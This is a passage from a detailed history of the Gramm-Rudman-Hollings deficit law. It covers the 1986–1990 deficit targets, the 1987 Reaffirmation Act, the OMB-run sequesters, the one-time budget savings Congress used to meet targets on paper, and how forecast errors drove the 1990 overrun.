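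In August, OMB and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) jointly estimated a deficit of $163.4 billion, the average of two very different forecasts. CBO expected a deficit of $173 billion under the Act's rules for the estimate, and $161 billion even if Congress carried out its budget resolution. OMB's figure must therefore have been about $154 billion, almost exactly at the level that would trigger a sequester. OMB assumed that growth would rebound to 4 percent in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deficit Figures Signal Need for Gramm-Rudman Cuts*. Congress would have had to save almost nothing if only OMB's estimate had counted, and about $19 billion if only CBO's had.

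Under the averaged estimate, a sequester would cut $19.4 billion, taking 5.6 percent from defense programs and 7.6 percent from the other programs subject to it. Penner said the armed forces would have to drop "a couple hundred thousand" soldiers and other personnel. But because of the $10 billion margin, Congress could avoid the sequester by finding $9.4 billion in savings.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was already close to passage, would save more than that. It lowered tax rates and removed many deductions and other tax breaks. Its sponsors meant it to raise about as much money as the old law over several years, but its provisions took effect at different times, and the estimators expected an extra $11 billion in fiscal 1987. Penner warned in the Los Angeles Times' *1987 Tax Windfall Could Help Meet Gramm-Rudman Target* that the law would add about $17 billion to the deficit the next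 year, when the target was due to fall by another $36 billion. James Miller, who had succeeded Stockman as OMB's director, said he would be "very unhappy" if Congress relied on the windfall alone. He proposed another $14 billion in savings, partly from selling more government assets and raising user fees.

### Meeting the target on paper

Congress passed further savings, although many of them were also temporary. If the Senate didn't act by midnight on Friday, September 19, it would have to vote on the across-the-board cuts. Early the next morning it approved a $13.3 billion package by 88 to 7. The House passed its own $15 billion package by 309 to 106 on September 24. The table lists the main items, taken from the Los Angeles Times articles *Senate Backs ‘Gimmick’ Deficit Cut Plan* and *‘87 Deficit Cuts Passed by House in ‘Magic Act’* (1986).

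| Measure | Senate bill ($ billion) | House bill ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of government loans | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Sale of Conrail, a freight railroad | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Stricter tax enforcement | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Other measures | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Total | 13.3 | 15.0 |

When the government sold a loan, it received cash at once but gave up the borrower's later repayments, so the sale lowered the deficit in 1987 and raised it in later years. Conrail could be sold only once, and Congress had spent years looking for an acceptable buyer. The savings from tax enforcement might have lasted, but nobody had shown that they would be as large as the figures in the bills.

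The House bill also made a $680 million payment to local governments five days earlier, in September instead of October. This shifted the cost from fiscal 1987 to fiscal 1986 and saved nothing. At that point, the Act imposed no penalty for adding to the 1986 deficit.

Few members defended the packages as good policy. Domenici said the Senate's was "as good as we can do", and William Armstrong, a Colorado Republican, called it "a package of smoke and mirrors" but said he would vote for it. House members would not challenge Reagan's opposition to tax increases and could not agree on more spending cuts. Butler Derrick, a South Carolina Democrat who had helped draft the House bill, conceded that its numbers "aren't real figures". He thought the alternatives were to make deep cuts or to go home having broken the previous year's promise.

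The final version passed on October 17. Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 739* lists a Senate vote of 61 to 25 and an expected saving of $11.7 billion, and its *99th Congress > House > Vote 889* lists a House vote of 305 to 70. Reagan welcomed the sale of Conrail when he signed the bill. But in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), he complained that the bill contained few spending cuts and would add about $2 billion to spending in 1987, mainly on Medicare.

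Together with the tax law and the year's appropriations, the bill brought the estimate down to about $151 billion, $3 billion below the trigger. The calculation still used the economic and technical assumptions from August. *Statement of Rudolph G. Penner* (Penner, 1987) shows how much the estimate changed once CBO updated those assumptions. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars, and some do not add up because of rounding.

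| | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline deficit, August 1986 | 184 | 150 | 127 | 96 | 69 |
| Effect of new laws | −32 | −9 | less than 0.5 | −5 | −10 |
| New economic assumptions | +10 | +11 | +15 | +19 | +25 |
| Other new estimates | +13 | +17 | +20 | +24 | +25 |
| CBO baseline deficit, January 1987 | 174 | 169 | 162 | 134 | 109 |
| Deficit target | 144 | 108 | 72 | 36 | 0 |

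The August baseline of $184 billion is higher than CBO's $173 billion estimate under the Act because CBO's usual baseline raised appropriations with inflation. By January the expected deficit was $20 billion over the trigger, but the snapshot had already ruled out a sequester. Weaker tax receipts accounted for part of the increase. Farm subsidies, health programs and the rescue of failing banks and savings institutions also cost more than CBO had expected. Such surprises were normal. Penner noted that technical errors alone had recently caused Congress's budget plans to miss the actual deficit by an average of $17 billion, well above the Act's $10 billion margin.

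The new laws saved $32 billion in 1987 but an average of only $6 billion a year from 1988 to 1991. The August estimate of the tax windfall was $11 billion, and CBO later calculated that asset sales, early loan repayments and other one-time spending cuts had lowered 1987 outlays by $15 billion. Subtracting both amounts from the $32 billion leaves about $6 billion, the same as the average saving in later years. The match is partly luck because the estimates were made at different times, but lasting savings were probably no more than about a fifth of the total.

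### How much of the fall Congress caused

The fiscal 1986 deficit was $221.2 billion, almost $50 billion above its target. The fiscal 1987 deficit was about $149 billion, which was about $5 billion above its target but $72 billion lower than the year before. In late 1987 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, cited the first reported figure, $148 billion, as evidence of "real progress".

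Most observers had expected the deficit to fall less, and they gave Congress little credit for the drop. In late 1986 analysts and many members of Congress predicted a deficit of around $180 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive*, CBO's projections implied that economic growth, low interest rates and other outside forces would account for more than three-quarters of the improvement. Penner's January figures are consistent with this. They show the deficit falling by $47 billion between 1986 and 1987, with $37 billion of that already in the August baseline, before the autumn's laws. Some of the $37 billion probably came from the fiscal 1986 sequester, whose defense savings arrived largely in later years. The new laws offset the upward revisions in the updated estimates and lowered the deficit a little further.

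Gramm insisted that the Act "clearly has worked". He said that discretionary spending had grown by an average of 11.2 percent in the past ten election years but would fall slightly in fiscal 1987, and that growth at the average rate would have added another $20 billion to the deficit. His comparison probably overstates the effect, since those election years included the high inflation of the 1970s. The evidence for a smaller effect was better. A little-noticed part of the Act made it harder to amend bills in ways that increased the deficit, and many people in Congress believed that this had kept new tax breaks out of the Senate's tax reform bill. For example, the Senate failed to restore a popular deduction for retirement savings, a change that would have cost $15 billion over five years.

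Stanley Collender, a budget analyst at the accounting firm Touche Ross, blamed the Supreme Court for the disappointing results and said that with an automatic trigger the law "really would have worked". The trigger probably would not have changed the result for fiscal 1987, because the original procedure would have used the same August assumptions and counted the same asset sales and tax windfall. Congress could have avoided a sequester in the same way. The loss of the trigger would matter more once Congress ran out of easy savings.

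That point was close in January 1987, when CBO's baseline deficit for fiscal 1988 was $61 billion above the target. Removing the excess through a sequester would have required cuts of 14 percent in defense programs and 20 percent in the others. Collender had already called the 1988 target "just not doable" and predicted that Congress would change the targets instead.

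## The 1987 Act: higher targets and a later date for balance

Congress changed the targets, as Collender had predicted. On September 29, 1987, Reagan signed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act (the 1987 Act). It raised the deficit targets, moved the date for a balanced budget from fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1993, and restored an automatic trigger.

### Why Congress reopened the law

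At a committee meeting in September 1986, Domenici asked OMB director Miller how in the world he intended to hit the $108 billion target for fiscal 1988. "With difficulty," Miller replied, and the room burst out laughing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Sends $9.4-Billion Budget Cut to Congress*. John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, said the tax reform bill would make the 1985 Act "a dead duck after 1987", because the bill would raise less money than the old tax law in 1988 and 1989.

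CBO estimated that the fiscal 1988 deficit would exceed the target by more than $50 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the House passed a budget in April 1987 that gave the deficit as a range, from $108 billion, which was exactly the target, to $132.5 billion. The 1985 Act barred any budget resolution with a deficit above the target, so the House probably used an optimistic forecast to comply and a second one to show a more likely result. The Senate also considered a 1988 budget based on more than one set of assumptions, according to the House of Representatives' *Increasing the Statutory Limit on the Public Debt* (1987), which contains the final text of the 1987 Act and the negotiators' explanation of it. The 1987 Act prohibited this practice in the Senate.

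On August 20, OMB and CBO sent Congress their last joint report. Their average deficit estimate for fiscal 1988 was $153.4 billion, $45.4 billion above the target. Because the Supreme Court had struck down GAO's role, cuts of that size could take effect only if Congress voted for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, both chambers postponed the vote while they rewrote the law.

Congress again acted on the deficit through a debt-limit bill. The Heritage Foundation's *Using the $2.3 Trillion Debt Ceiling to Balance the Budget* had argued that only another showdown over borrowing would make Congress restore the trigger. The House passed a debt-limit increase in June, and the Senate attached an amendment by Gramm that revised the 1985 Act. The Treasury's temporary borrowing authority expired on September 23, and without an increase the government would be unable to pay its debts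 from October 1. The House adopted the final text by 230 to 176 on September 22 and the Senate by 64 to 34 the next day, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 313* and *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 262*. The bill raised the debt limit to $2.8 trillion.

In 1987 Congress used the debt limit to pressure the President, as the Senate sponsors had used it to pressure the House in 1985. Reagan wanted the limit raised without amendments and said he had "no choice" but to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Angry Reagan Assails Congress on Debt Law* (1987).

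### The new targets

The table compares the two schedules in billions of dollars. The 1985 Act set no targets after 1991, so the total uses zero as that Act's limit for 1992 and 1993.

| Fiscal year | 1985 Act target | 1987 Act target | Increase | Change from the year before under the 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 36 | 0 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 64 | −8 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 64 | −36 |
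| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 64 | −36 |
| 1992 | 0 | 28 | 28 | −36 |
| 1993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −28 |
| Total | 216 | 472 | 256 | −144 |

Over these six years, the 1987 Act more than doubled the total deficits that the law permitted, allowing the government to borrow another $256 billion. Both schedules started from the 1987 target of $144 billion. The 1985 Act would have lowered it to zero in four equal steps of $36 billion. The 1987 Act delayed those steps until 1990, keeping the target at $144 billion in 1988 and lowering it by only $8 billion in 1989.

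Fiscal 1990 would begin in October 1989, after the 1988 elections and under a new President. The Los Angeles Times noted that the new debt limit would also last until May 1989, when Reagan's successor would be in office. This timing suited members of Congress facing voters in 1988, but that does not prove they chose it for that reason. At the signing, Reagan objected on taxes and defense but did not mention the later date.

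The Senate's version would have balanced the budget a year sooner. Its targets of $150 billion, $130 billion, $90 billion, $45 billion and zero added up to $415 billion in deficits, $57 billion less than the negotiators allowed. The Heritage Foundation had already criticized a plan to push the targets back by a single year, comparing Congress to a dieter who gorges today and intends to resume the diet later.

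### Smaller cuts in the first two years

The 1987 Act also limited how much a sequester could cut in fiscal 1988 and 1989. For 1988, the size of the cuts did not depend on the target. Congress and the President had to save $23 billion, measured from the deficit expected under the laws in force on January 1, 1987, and a sequester would supply whatever they had not saved by the deadline. Let *A* be the savings that they had enacted since January 1, in billions of dollars. Then

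cuts for 1988 = 23 − *A*

For 1989, the measurement started on January 1, 1988, and the target mattered again. Let *E* be the amount by which the estimated deficit exceeded the target. If *E* was no more than the $10 billion margin, no sequester took place. Otherwise,

cuts for 1989 = the smaller of *E* and 36 − *A*

The cuts could not exceed $23 billion in 1988 or $36 billion in 1989, even if new laws had made the deficit larger. Suppose Congress had saved $20 billion for 1989 and OMB still estimated a deficit of $190 billion, $54 billion above the target. A sequester would then have cut only the remaining $16 billion, leaving the deficit $38 billion over the target. From 1990 on, a sequester again had to remove the entire excess.

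For 1988 and 1989, the law now mostly required a certain amount of savings instead of a certain deficit. A budget resolution could exceed the deficit target if it saved $23 billion for 1988 or $36 billion for 1989, and the President's 1989 budget could do the same.

A change in the baseline made these amounts easier to save. OMB and CBO now had to add inflation to appropriations that Congress had not yet passed, and the Act set the rate at 4.2 percent for most 1988 spending. If Congress gave a program the same number of dollars as the year before, the inflation adjustment counted as a saving. The change also raised the official deficit estimate, which made the targets somewhat stricter from 1990.

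### OMB takes over the trigger

To satisfy the Supreme Court, the 1987 Act gave the decision to OMB's director, who worked for the President. CBO would send its estimates to OMB and Congress each August 20. OMB would issue its own report on August 25, and the President had to order the cuts it listed without changing them. The rest of the timetable stayed much the same, with revised reports and a final order in October.

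OMB had to give "due regard" to CBO's report and explain how its own figures differed, including any difference of more than $5 million in a single account. But it did not have to accept CBO's figures, and the two offices no longer averaged their estimates. This could matter a great deal, because OMB's estimate for fiscal 1987 had been well below CBO's.

The House had refused to trust OMB with the trigger in 1985, and Congress still tried to limit its discretion. The Senate wanted the Comptroller General to review the estimates before OMB made its decision. It also wanted Congress to be able to set the values of 14 economic variables, within the range of the official forecasts. The negotiators dropped both ideas and wrote narrower rules:

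- OMB had to use the economic and technical assumptions that the President published in a budget update each July 15. For fiscal 1988, it had to keep the ones it had used on August 20.
- Its estimate of Medicare spending could not differ by more than 1 percent from the President's January estimate for current policy.
- Its estimate of how quickly agencies would spend their money could not differ by more than half of 1 percent from the previous year's, after adjusting for changes in the mix of programs.

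These rules made it harder for OMB to adjust its figures in late August to avoid a sequester, but they did not stop it from publishing an optimistic economic forecast in July.

The 1987 Act also required OMB to publish, for comparison, a calculation of the cuts using CBO's technical assumptions, but OMB's own assumptions determined the President's order. Lynch writes that the Act required OMB to calculate the cuts with CBO's assumptions, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the law's text.

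GAO kept only the job of checking afterward whether the order and OMB's reports had followed the law. If a court struck down the new trigger too, Congress could vote on cuts based on CBO's report.

The Act also gave Congress a fast way to cancel a sequester. Within ten session days after OMB's final report, the majority leader of either chamber could introduce a resolution to change the President's order. The resolution could go straight to the floor without going through committee, and Senate debate was limited to ten hours. The President still had to sign the resolution, unless Congress overrode a veto.

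### Rules against one-time savings

In 1986 Congress had met the target partly by selling assets and moving payments between years. The 1987 Act tried to stop both.

Asset sales and early loan repayments no longer lowered the official deficit estimate or counted toward the required savings. The Act made exceptions for sales that Congress had ordered before September 18, 1987, and for routine sales at the level of fiscal 1986. This rule would have excluded the sales of Conrail and of government loans, which made up more than half of each chamber's savings package in 1986.

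A separate rule covered measures that moved spending or revenue into an adjacent fiscal year. Such a shift counted as a change in the deficit only if the law making it stated that the shift was a necessary but secondary result of a significant policy change, provided for contingencies, or produced savings through greater efficiency or changes in a program's requirements. The Senate had proposed a numerical test, counting a shift if it lowered the deficit for the two years combined by at least $100 million. The final version depended more on judgment and on how Congress worded the law. It probably would not have excluded the 1987 tax windfall, because that was a side effect of a major tax reform.

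The Act set separate rules for Medicare because the government could lower a year's spending by paying hospitals and doctors more slowly. For fiscal 1988, OMB could not assume that payments would slow, and before November 21 the administration could not issue new policies meant mainly to delay them.

The Act also extended a Senate rule against unrelated provisions in reconciliation bills. Senators could now object to a provision that raised the deficit after the years the bill covered, unless other measures in the same part of the bill offset the increase. This was meant to discourage bills that saved money at first and cost more later. Overturning the presiding officer's ruling on such an objection took 60 votes if no seats were vacant.

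The new estimating rules took effect immediately. OMB's October estimate of the fiscal 1988 deficit was $163.0 billion, even though OMB had to use its August assumptions. The average of the OMB and CBO estimates in August had been $153.4 billion. If OMB's August figure was below CBO's, as it had been the year before, the change in rules raised OMB's estimate by roughly $10 billion or more.

### The fiscal 1988 sequester

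When Reagan signed the Act, he and the Democrats had no agreed plan for saving the $23 billion. Democrats wanted to raise $12 billion of it through taxes. In the Rose Garden, Reagan called for domestic cuts and said that people who wanted higher taxes or a weaker defense were "nuts" (Reagan Library transcript, 1987). *President Signs Deficit Bill--Unhappily* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said "Beats me" when asked afterward where the money would come from.

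Reagan also complained that the Act exempted more of the domestic budget than before. Most of these exemptions came from laws he had already signed, and the 1987 Act added them to its own list. In 1986, for example, Congress had exempted the inflation increases in federal pensions, which had been the first thing a sequester cut under the 1985 Act. Reagan said the exemptions would make the defense cuts deep, but defense had to supply half of the savings no matter how long the list was.

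Members of Congress disagreed about whether automatic cuts would help. Dan Rostenkowski, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the House tax committee, said no real deficit reduction would happen unless the trigger "is cocked". Silvio Conte, a Massachusetts Republican, called the law "a mindless process". The Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted both in early October.

Because the Act passed late, Congress moved the fiscal 1988 deadlines into October and November. CBO issued its report on October 15. On October 19, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. OMB published its report the next day, as scheduled, and Reagan issued an initial order withholding money until the final decision on November 20.

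On October 26, Reagan met congressional leaders of both parties to begin negotiating a deficit agreement, which they hoped would calm investors. That day the Heritage Foundation's *An Eight-Point Presidential Agenda for the Budget Summit* (1987) described the automatic cuts as the President's "ace in the hole". It advised him to demand large spending concessions before considering a tax increase.

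People who depended on domestic programs were more worried. Susan Frost, who directed a coalition of education groups, told Education Week (1987) that the cuts would be "a massive disaster", about twice as large as those of 1986. Both chambers had recently passed bills that raised education funding by $1.5 billion, to about $21 billion, and Frost expected a sequester to wipe out essentially all of the increase. The final order cut nondefense programs by 8.5 percent, which would be about $1.8 billion if it applied to the full $21 billion.

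Reagan and the congressional leaders announced an agreement on November 20, the day of the final order. The plan would reduce the deficit by $30.2 billion in fiscal 1988 and by nearly $46 billion in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deficit-Cut Agreement Reached* (1987). It included:

- $9 billion in new taxes in the first year and $14 billion in the second, with no change in income tax rates;
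- military outlays of $285.4 billion in 1988, which was $12 billion less than Reagan had requested;
- savings in 1988 of $2 billion from Medicare and $900 million from farm price supports;
- higher fees, stricter tax enforcement, and sales of government assets.

The negotiators left the inflation increases in Social Security and other pensions alone.

Congress had not yet turned the plan into law, so Reagan let the sequester take effect. Defense programs lost 10.5 percent, with military personnel exempt, and most nondefense programs subject to the order lost 8.5 percent. The Los Angeles Times put the total at $23 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives $20.0 billion, which is the gap between OMB's final estimate of $164.0 billion and the target. The Act did not base the 1988 cuts on that gap, so $23 billion is probably correct unless new laws had already saved $3 billion.

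Dairy price supports immediately dropped by 8.5 percent, and Medicare's payments to doctors and hospitals dropped by 2.3 percent. Medicare cuts were usually limited to 2 percent, but the Act allowed a larger cut for the rest of the year to make up for the seven weeks already passed. Elsewhere the public noticed little. Agencies moved money between accounts to avoid layoffs, and Reagan agreed to keep the effects small while Congress wrote the necessary bills.

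Those bills became law on December 22, canceling both sequester orders and restoring the money. By CBO's measure, the laws saved $34 billion in fiscal 1988, about $4 billion more than the negotiators had promised.

### Whether the threat worked

The outcome resembled the compromise Gramm had wanted the 1985 Act to force. Reagan accepted new taxes less than two months after calling the idea nuts, and Democrats accepted Medicare savings and more military spending than the House had approved. The agreement also saved more than the sequester would have. Robert Michel, the House Republican leader, said the start of the automatic cuts had helped "nudge the process along".

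The stock market crash makes it hard to say how much the law contributed to the deal. Reagan and the Democrats had made no visible progress in the three weeks between the signing and the crash, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the crash prompted the negotiations. *A Decade of Budget Summitry* (Merski 1990) credits both the crash and the approaching cuts. The crash probably brought the two sides together, and the November deadline probably pushed them to finish. Without the crash, they might still have reached a deal in the last days before the final order, or they might have let the cuts stand. Marlin Fitzwater, Reagan's spokesman, said the President was prepared to use the sequester to reduce the deficit "if necessary".

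A less favorable reading is that Congress and the President withdrew the cuts as soon as they began to hurt. The cancellation in December is only weak evidence for this, because a threat meant to produce an agreement should end once there is one, and the replacement laws saved more money on paper. But some of the replacement savings were of poor quality. The plan counted asset sales, which the 1987 Act had excluded from the required savings two months earlier. That exclusion applied to calculating a sequester, so a law that canceled the sequester could avoid it. Bob Packwood, an Oregon Republican who had helped to negotiate the agreement, called it "a miserable little pittance".

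The September rewrite is better evidence that Congress would not tolerate large cuts. Faced with a required cut of $45.4 billion, Congress changed the law to cap the sequester at $23 billion. The threat that helped produce the November agreement was therefore one Congress had already reduced to a size it could accept.

The fiscal 1988 deficit was $155.1 billion, $5.4 billion higher than the year before. Merski treats this increase as a sign that the summit failed, and points out that the deficit fell most in years without a summit beforehand. This comparison is unfair because leaders tended to hold summits when they expected the deficit to be especially high. In November 1987, congressional estimates implied a 1988 deficit of about $180 billion if nobody acted, about $25 billion more than the actual deficit. The actual deficit was still $11 billion above the new target and $47 billion above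 the old one.

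## 1988–1990: meeting the targets on paper

After the 1987 Act, whether a sequester took place depended only on OMB's October estimate. The estimates for fiscal 1989 and 1990 were fairly close to the targets, even though the actual deficits were not. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target | Trigger | OMB's October estimate | CBO's October estimate | Actual deficit |
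|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 136 | 146 | 145.5 | 151.8 | about 152 |
| 1990 | 100 | 110 | 116.1 | 141.3 | 220.4 |

### Fiscal 1989: half a billion dollars to spare

OMB's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) put the deficit $0.5 billion below the level that would trigger a sequester. In his covering letter, Miller praised Congress for its "fiscal restraint", but his own figures showed that new laws and regulations had added $5.2 billion to the deficit since January, mostly for disaster relief. The August estimate had been $144.0 billion, $2 billion below the trigger, and by mid-October Congress and the agencies had used up $1.4 billion of that room. The $10 billion margin was meant to allow for forecasting errors, but in practice it had become part of the target.

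If CBO's estimate had counted, a sequester would have cut $15.8 billion. The two estimates differed by $6.4 billion, mostly because CBO expected higher interest rates, unemployment and inflation. OMB pointed out that the gap was less than three-quarters of 1 percent of federal receipts or outlays. Two honest forecasters could easily disagree by that much, but here it determined whether the Act required those cuts or none.

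OMB also wrote that its figure was not its usual projection of the actual deficit, because the Act dictated many of the assumptions. The deficit came to $152 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Budget Deficit Dips to $152 Billion in Fiscal ’89*. That almost matched CBO's estimate, but partly by coincidence, because during 1989 the government added several billion dollars of costs to the fiscal year that neither office had expected in October 1988.

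### A plan based on a favorable forecast

The target for fiscal 1990 was $36 billion lower. In April 1989 the new George H. W. Bush administration and congressional leaders agreed on a plan to meet it. *Current Status of the Bipartisan Budget Agreement and the Congressional Budget Resolution* (Blum 1990), a CBO staff memorandum, describes what happened to the plan, which promised $28 billion in savings and a deficit of $99.4 billion.

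The negotiators started from CBO's baseline but replaced its economic and technical assumptions with the administration's more optimistic ones. Under CBO's assumptions, the same plan would have left a deficit of $119.4 billion. Blum writes that participants generally admitted during the talks that those economic assumptions were too optimistic.

Some of the savings were also doubtful. The plan included $5.7 billion from new asset sales, which the 1987 Act barred from OMB's calculation, and $2.7 billion from user fees. Blum calls both "suspect from the beginning". Another $1.8 billion came from removing the Postal Service from the budget, an accounting change that did not reduce government spending.

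The 1987 Act left OMB free to choose its economic forecast. In the assumptions it published on July 18, 1989, OMB expected the economy to grow 2.4 percent in fiscal 1990 and ten-year Treasury notes to yield 7.8 percent. CBO expected 1.9 percent and 8.2 percent.

Together with technical disagreements, these seemingly small differences put the two offices' estimates $25 billion apart by October, four times the gap a year earlier. According to CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989), the Act would have required cuts of 10.7 percent in defense programs and 15.6 percent in other programs under CBO's figure of $141.3 billion.

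One of the 1987 Act's limits on OMB made OMB's estimate less realistic. *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1990* (OMB, 1989) shows that OMB had to subtract $4.0 billion from its estimate because it expected new defense money to be spent faster than the limit on year-to-year changes allowed.

### Paydays and crop payments

The Defense Department moved an armed forces payday from October 1, 1989, the first day of fiscal 1990, to Friday, September 29, which put the cost in fiscal 1989. The government also sent farmers some of their crop subsidies early. Together these changes lowered the 1990 deficit by $4 billion and raised the 1989 deficit by the same amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law*. The decision on a fiscal 1989 sequester was by then almost a year old, so the higher 1989 deficit had no consequences under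 the Act.

The 1987 Act had tried to stop this practice, but its ban covered only shifts that resulted from a law or regulation. CBO explained that the ban did not apply because no new law or regulation had caused either change. According to a Washington Post editorial reprinted in *Shifts From One Year to Another*, a legal commentary on the ban, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered the early payday under authority that Congress gave the department a couple of years before. The editorial suggested that the government pay all its employees for all of fiscal 1990 on September 30, so that the deficit "would positively melt away".

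October 1 was a Sunday, so the department had an ordinary reason to pay on the Friday before. The early crop payments are harder to explain by the calendar.

When Congress did pass a law, it could also avoid the ban by stating in the law that the shift met one of the exceptions. The Senate's original version had left the estimates to the budget committees, but House negotiators insisted on letting each law make its own declaration. The commentary lists several laws that did so, including one from June 1989 on advance payments to farmers. Part of a December 1987 law declared that it qualified for an exception without naming one. The commentary concludes that the rule had become "an easily-avoided prohibition on budget gimmickry".

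### The savings and loan rescue

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for home mortgages. By 1989 hundreds of them were insolvent, and the federal government had to cover the losses because it insured their deposits. A law signed on August 9, 1989, created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to close or sell the failed institutions and provided $50 billion for the work.

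Congress and the administration planned to spend up to $20 billion of the money before fiscal 1989 ended on September 30, when that year's target no longer mattered. The RTC would need the other $30 billion in fiscal 1990 and 1991, so they could not do the same with it. Instead, an outside agency set up for the purpose borrowed that money. Its borrowing did not count toward the deficit, but the funds it passed to the government counted as federal income.

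As a result, a law to pay for failed thrifts reduced the official fiscal 1990 deficit by $12.8 billion, according to OMB. Without it, OMB's October deficit estimate would have been $128.9 billion, and the sequester would have been $28.9 billion instead of $16.1 billion. In CBO's accounts, the same law increased the 1990 deficit by $3.7 billion, according to Blum. The two offices probably made different assumptions about how quickly the RTC would spend the borrowed money. The 1987 rules against asset sales and shifted payments did not cover this arrangement.

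The first part of the plan fell short. The RTC could not finish selling five large thrifts by September 30, and the government spent $9.1 billion on rescues in fiscal 1989 instead of the planned $18.8 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported. The rest of the cost fell in fiscal 1990.

The RTC also needed working capital, the cash to take over and hold failed thrifts' assets until it could sell them. The administration deliberately left this out of the estimates in its January 1990 budget, explaining that the treatment of such transactions under the Act was a problem, according to CBO's *An Analysis of the President's Budgetary Proposals for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990). Soon afterward, the Justice Department advised that the RTC could borrow from the Federal Financing Bank, the government's own lender. CBO expected it to borrow about $24 billion that way in fiscal 1990, and this time the spending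 counted in the deficit, though the sequester for the year was already final.

CBO wanted to exclude most of the RTC's spending from the Act's calculations, much as the 1987 Act excluded asset sales, and it had a reasonable case. It argued that rescue spending belonged in the budget totals but did not affect national saving or consumption the way most federal spending does. Insured depositors were keeping money they already had, and the RTC would recover part of its spending in later years by selling assets. The 1989 law instead let borrowed money improve the official figure for the year.

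### The fiscal 1990 sequester

Even with these methods, OMB's estimate was $6.1 billion over the trigger. On August 25, 1989, Bush issued an initial order to hold back $16.2 billion starting October 1. Congress could have avoided the cuts by passing enough savings to bring the estimate down to $110 billion, but it did not finish its deficit reduction bill in time. On October 16, Bush issued a final order for $16.1 billion, which cut defense programs by 4.3 percent and most other programs subject to it by 5.3 percent. This time he did not exempt military personnel.

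The threat had failed partly because the bill in Congress contained new tax breaks and spending programs as well as savings. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, called it "Rosemary's Baby" after voting in committee for a version that would supposedly save $14 billion that year but would increase the deficit in the long run. Carol Cox, head of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, said Congress had written something worse than the automatic cuts. The Senate removed most of the additions on October 13. Two days later, OMB's director, Richard Darman, said the sequester might be the best choice available because "at least it's real."

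The sequester had also become less frightening. By OMB's count, 64 percent of federal outlays were exempt. Reischauer (1990), by then CBO's director, told a House subcommittee the following April that taking half the cuts from defense was "far less daunting" now that the administration was proposing sizable reductions there. Agencies mostly ignored the cuts at first because they expected Congress to cancel them, as it had in 1987.

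The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, which became law on December 19, canceled most of the cuts, reducing the sequester from $16.1 billion to $5.75 billion. Bush ordered the smaller cuts on December 27 in *Final Order for Emergency Deficit Control Measures for Fiscal Year 1990* (Bush 1989), which took effect retroactively from October 16. The cuts fell to 1.5 percent for defense programs and 1.4 percent for the others, according to GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1990* (1990). The Congressional Research Service reports that the 1985 Act's crediting rule lowered the expected savings to $4.55 billion.

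Together with the savings in the new laws, these cuts were supposed to bring the estimate just under $110 billion. A few weeks later, in January 1990, OMB raised its estimate to $122 billion, too late to trigger further cuts.

GAO's *Effects of the Fiscal Year 1990 Sequester* (1991) examined five civilian agencies and found that the remaining cuts did minimal harm, partly because the agencies' appropriations had grown. Most of the accounts lost less than the full sequester percentage of their final funding.

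### Why the deficit reached $220 billion

The economist Alan Auerbach expressed the weakness of the fixed targets as a short calculation. In the notation used here, let *F* be the forecast of a year's deficit before new laws, *P* the change that new laws make (negative if they save money), *E* the economic errors in the forecast, and *T* the technical errors. The actual deficit *D* is then

*D* = *F* + *P* + *E* + *T*

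The Act required the forecast, after new laws, to be no higher than the target *G*. Ignoring the margin, if Congress does just enough to comply, then *F* + *P* = *G*, and so

*D* = *G* + *E* + *T*

Auerbach (1994) points out in *The U.S. Fiscal Problem* that the government therefore misses the target by the sum of the economic and technical errors. These errors usually made the deficit larger, whereas errors that averaged zero would have put it below the target about as often as above it.

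This version assumes that the forecast already includes all of the year's legislation. In reality Congress also passed laws that its plan had not included, and it failed to pass some of the savings that the plan had promised. Call the effect of both *L*. Then

*D* = *G* + *E* + *T* + *L*

CBO's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1994) divides each year's overrun into these three parts. It measures them against Congress's budget resolution, which in both years projected a deficit close to the target. The figures are in billions of dollars.

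| | Fiscal 1989 | Fiscal 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit target (*G*) | 136 | 100 |
| Economic errors (*E*) | −20 | 49 |
| Technical errors (*T*) | 20 | 50 |
| Deficit by Auerbach's equation | 136 | 199 |
| Unplanned laws and missing savings (*L*) | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 153 | 219 |

For fiscal 1990 the total is within about $1 billion of the actual deficit. Forecast errors account for $99 billion of the overrun and legislation for $20 billion.

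The economic errors came mainly from revenue, which fell $36 billion short because the economy was weaker than the resolution had assumed. Another $13 billion came from higher spending, mostly on interest. The savings and loan crisis caused most of the technical errors, because CBO counts nearly all unexpected deposit insurance costs as technical, even when they depend on what Congress decides to fund. CBO's *The Economic and Budget Outlook* (1991) puts the fiscal 1990 deficit without deposit insurance at $162 billion, which is still $62 billion over the target.

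According to Blum's more detailed account of the legislation, by the spring of 1990 Congress had delivered only $9 billion of the $28 billion in savings the plan had promised. The table breaks down the $19 billion shortfall.

| Cause | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Repeal of catastrophic health insurance | 4.7 |
| Savings and loan law | 3.7 |
| Asset sales that did not take place | 3.7 |
| User fees and similar charges not collected | 2.4 |
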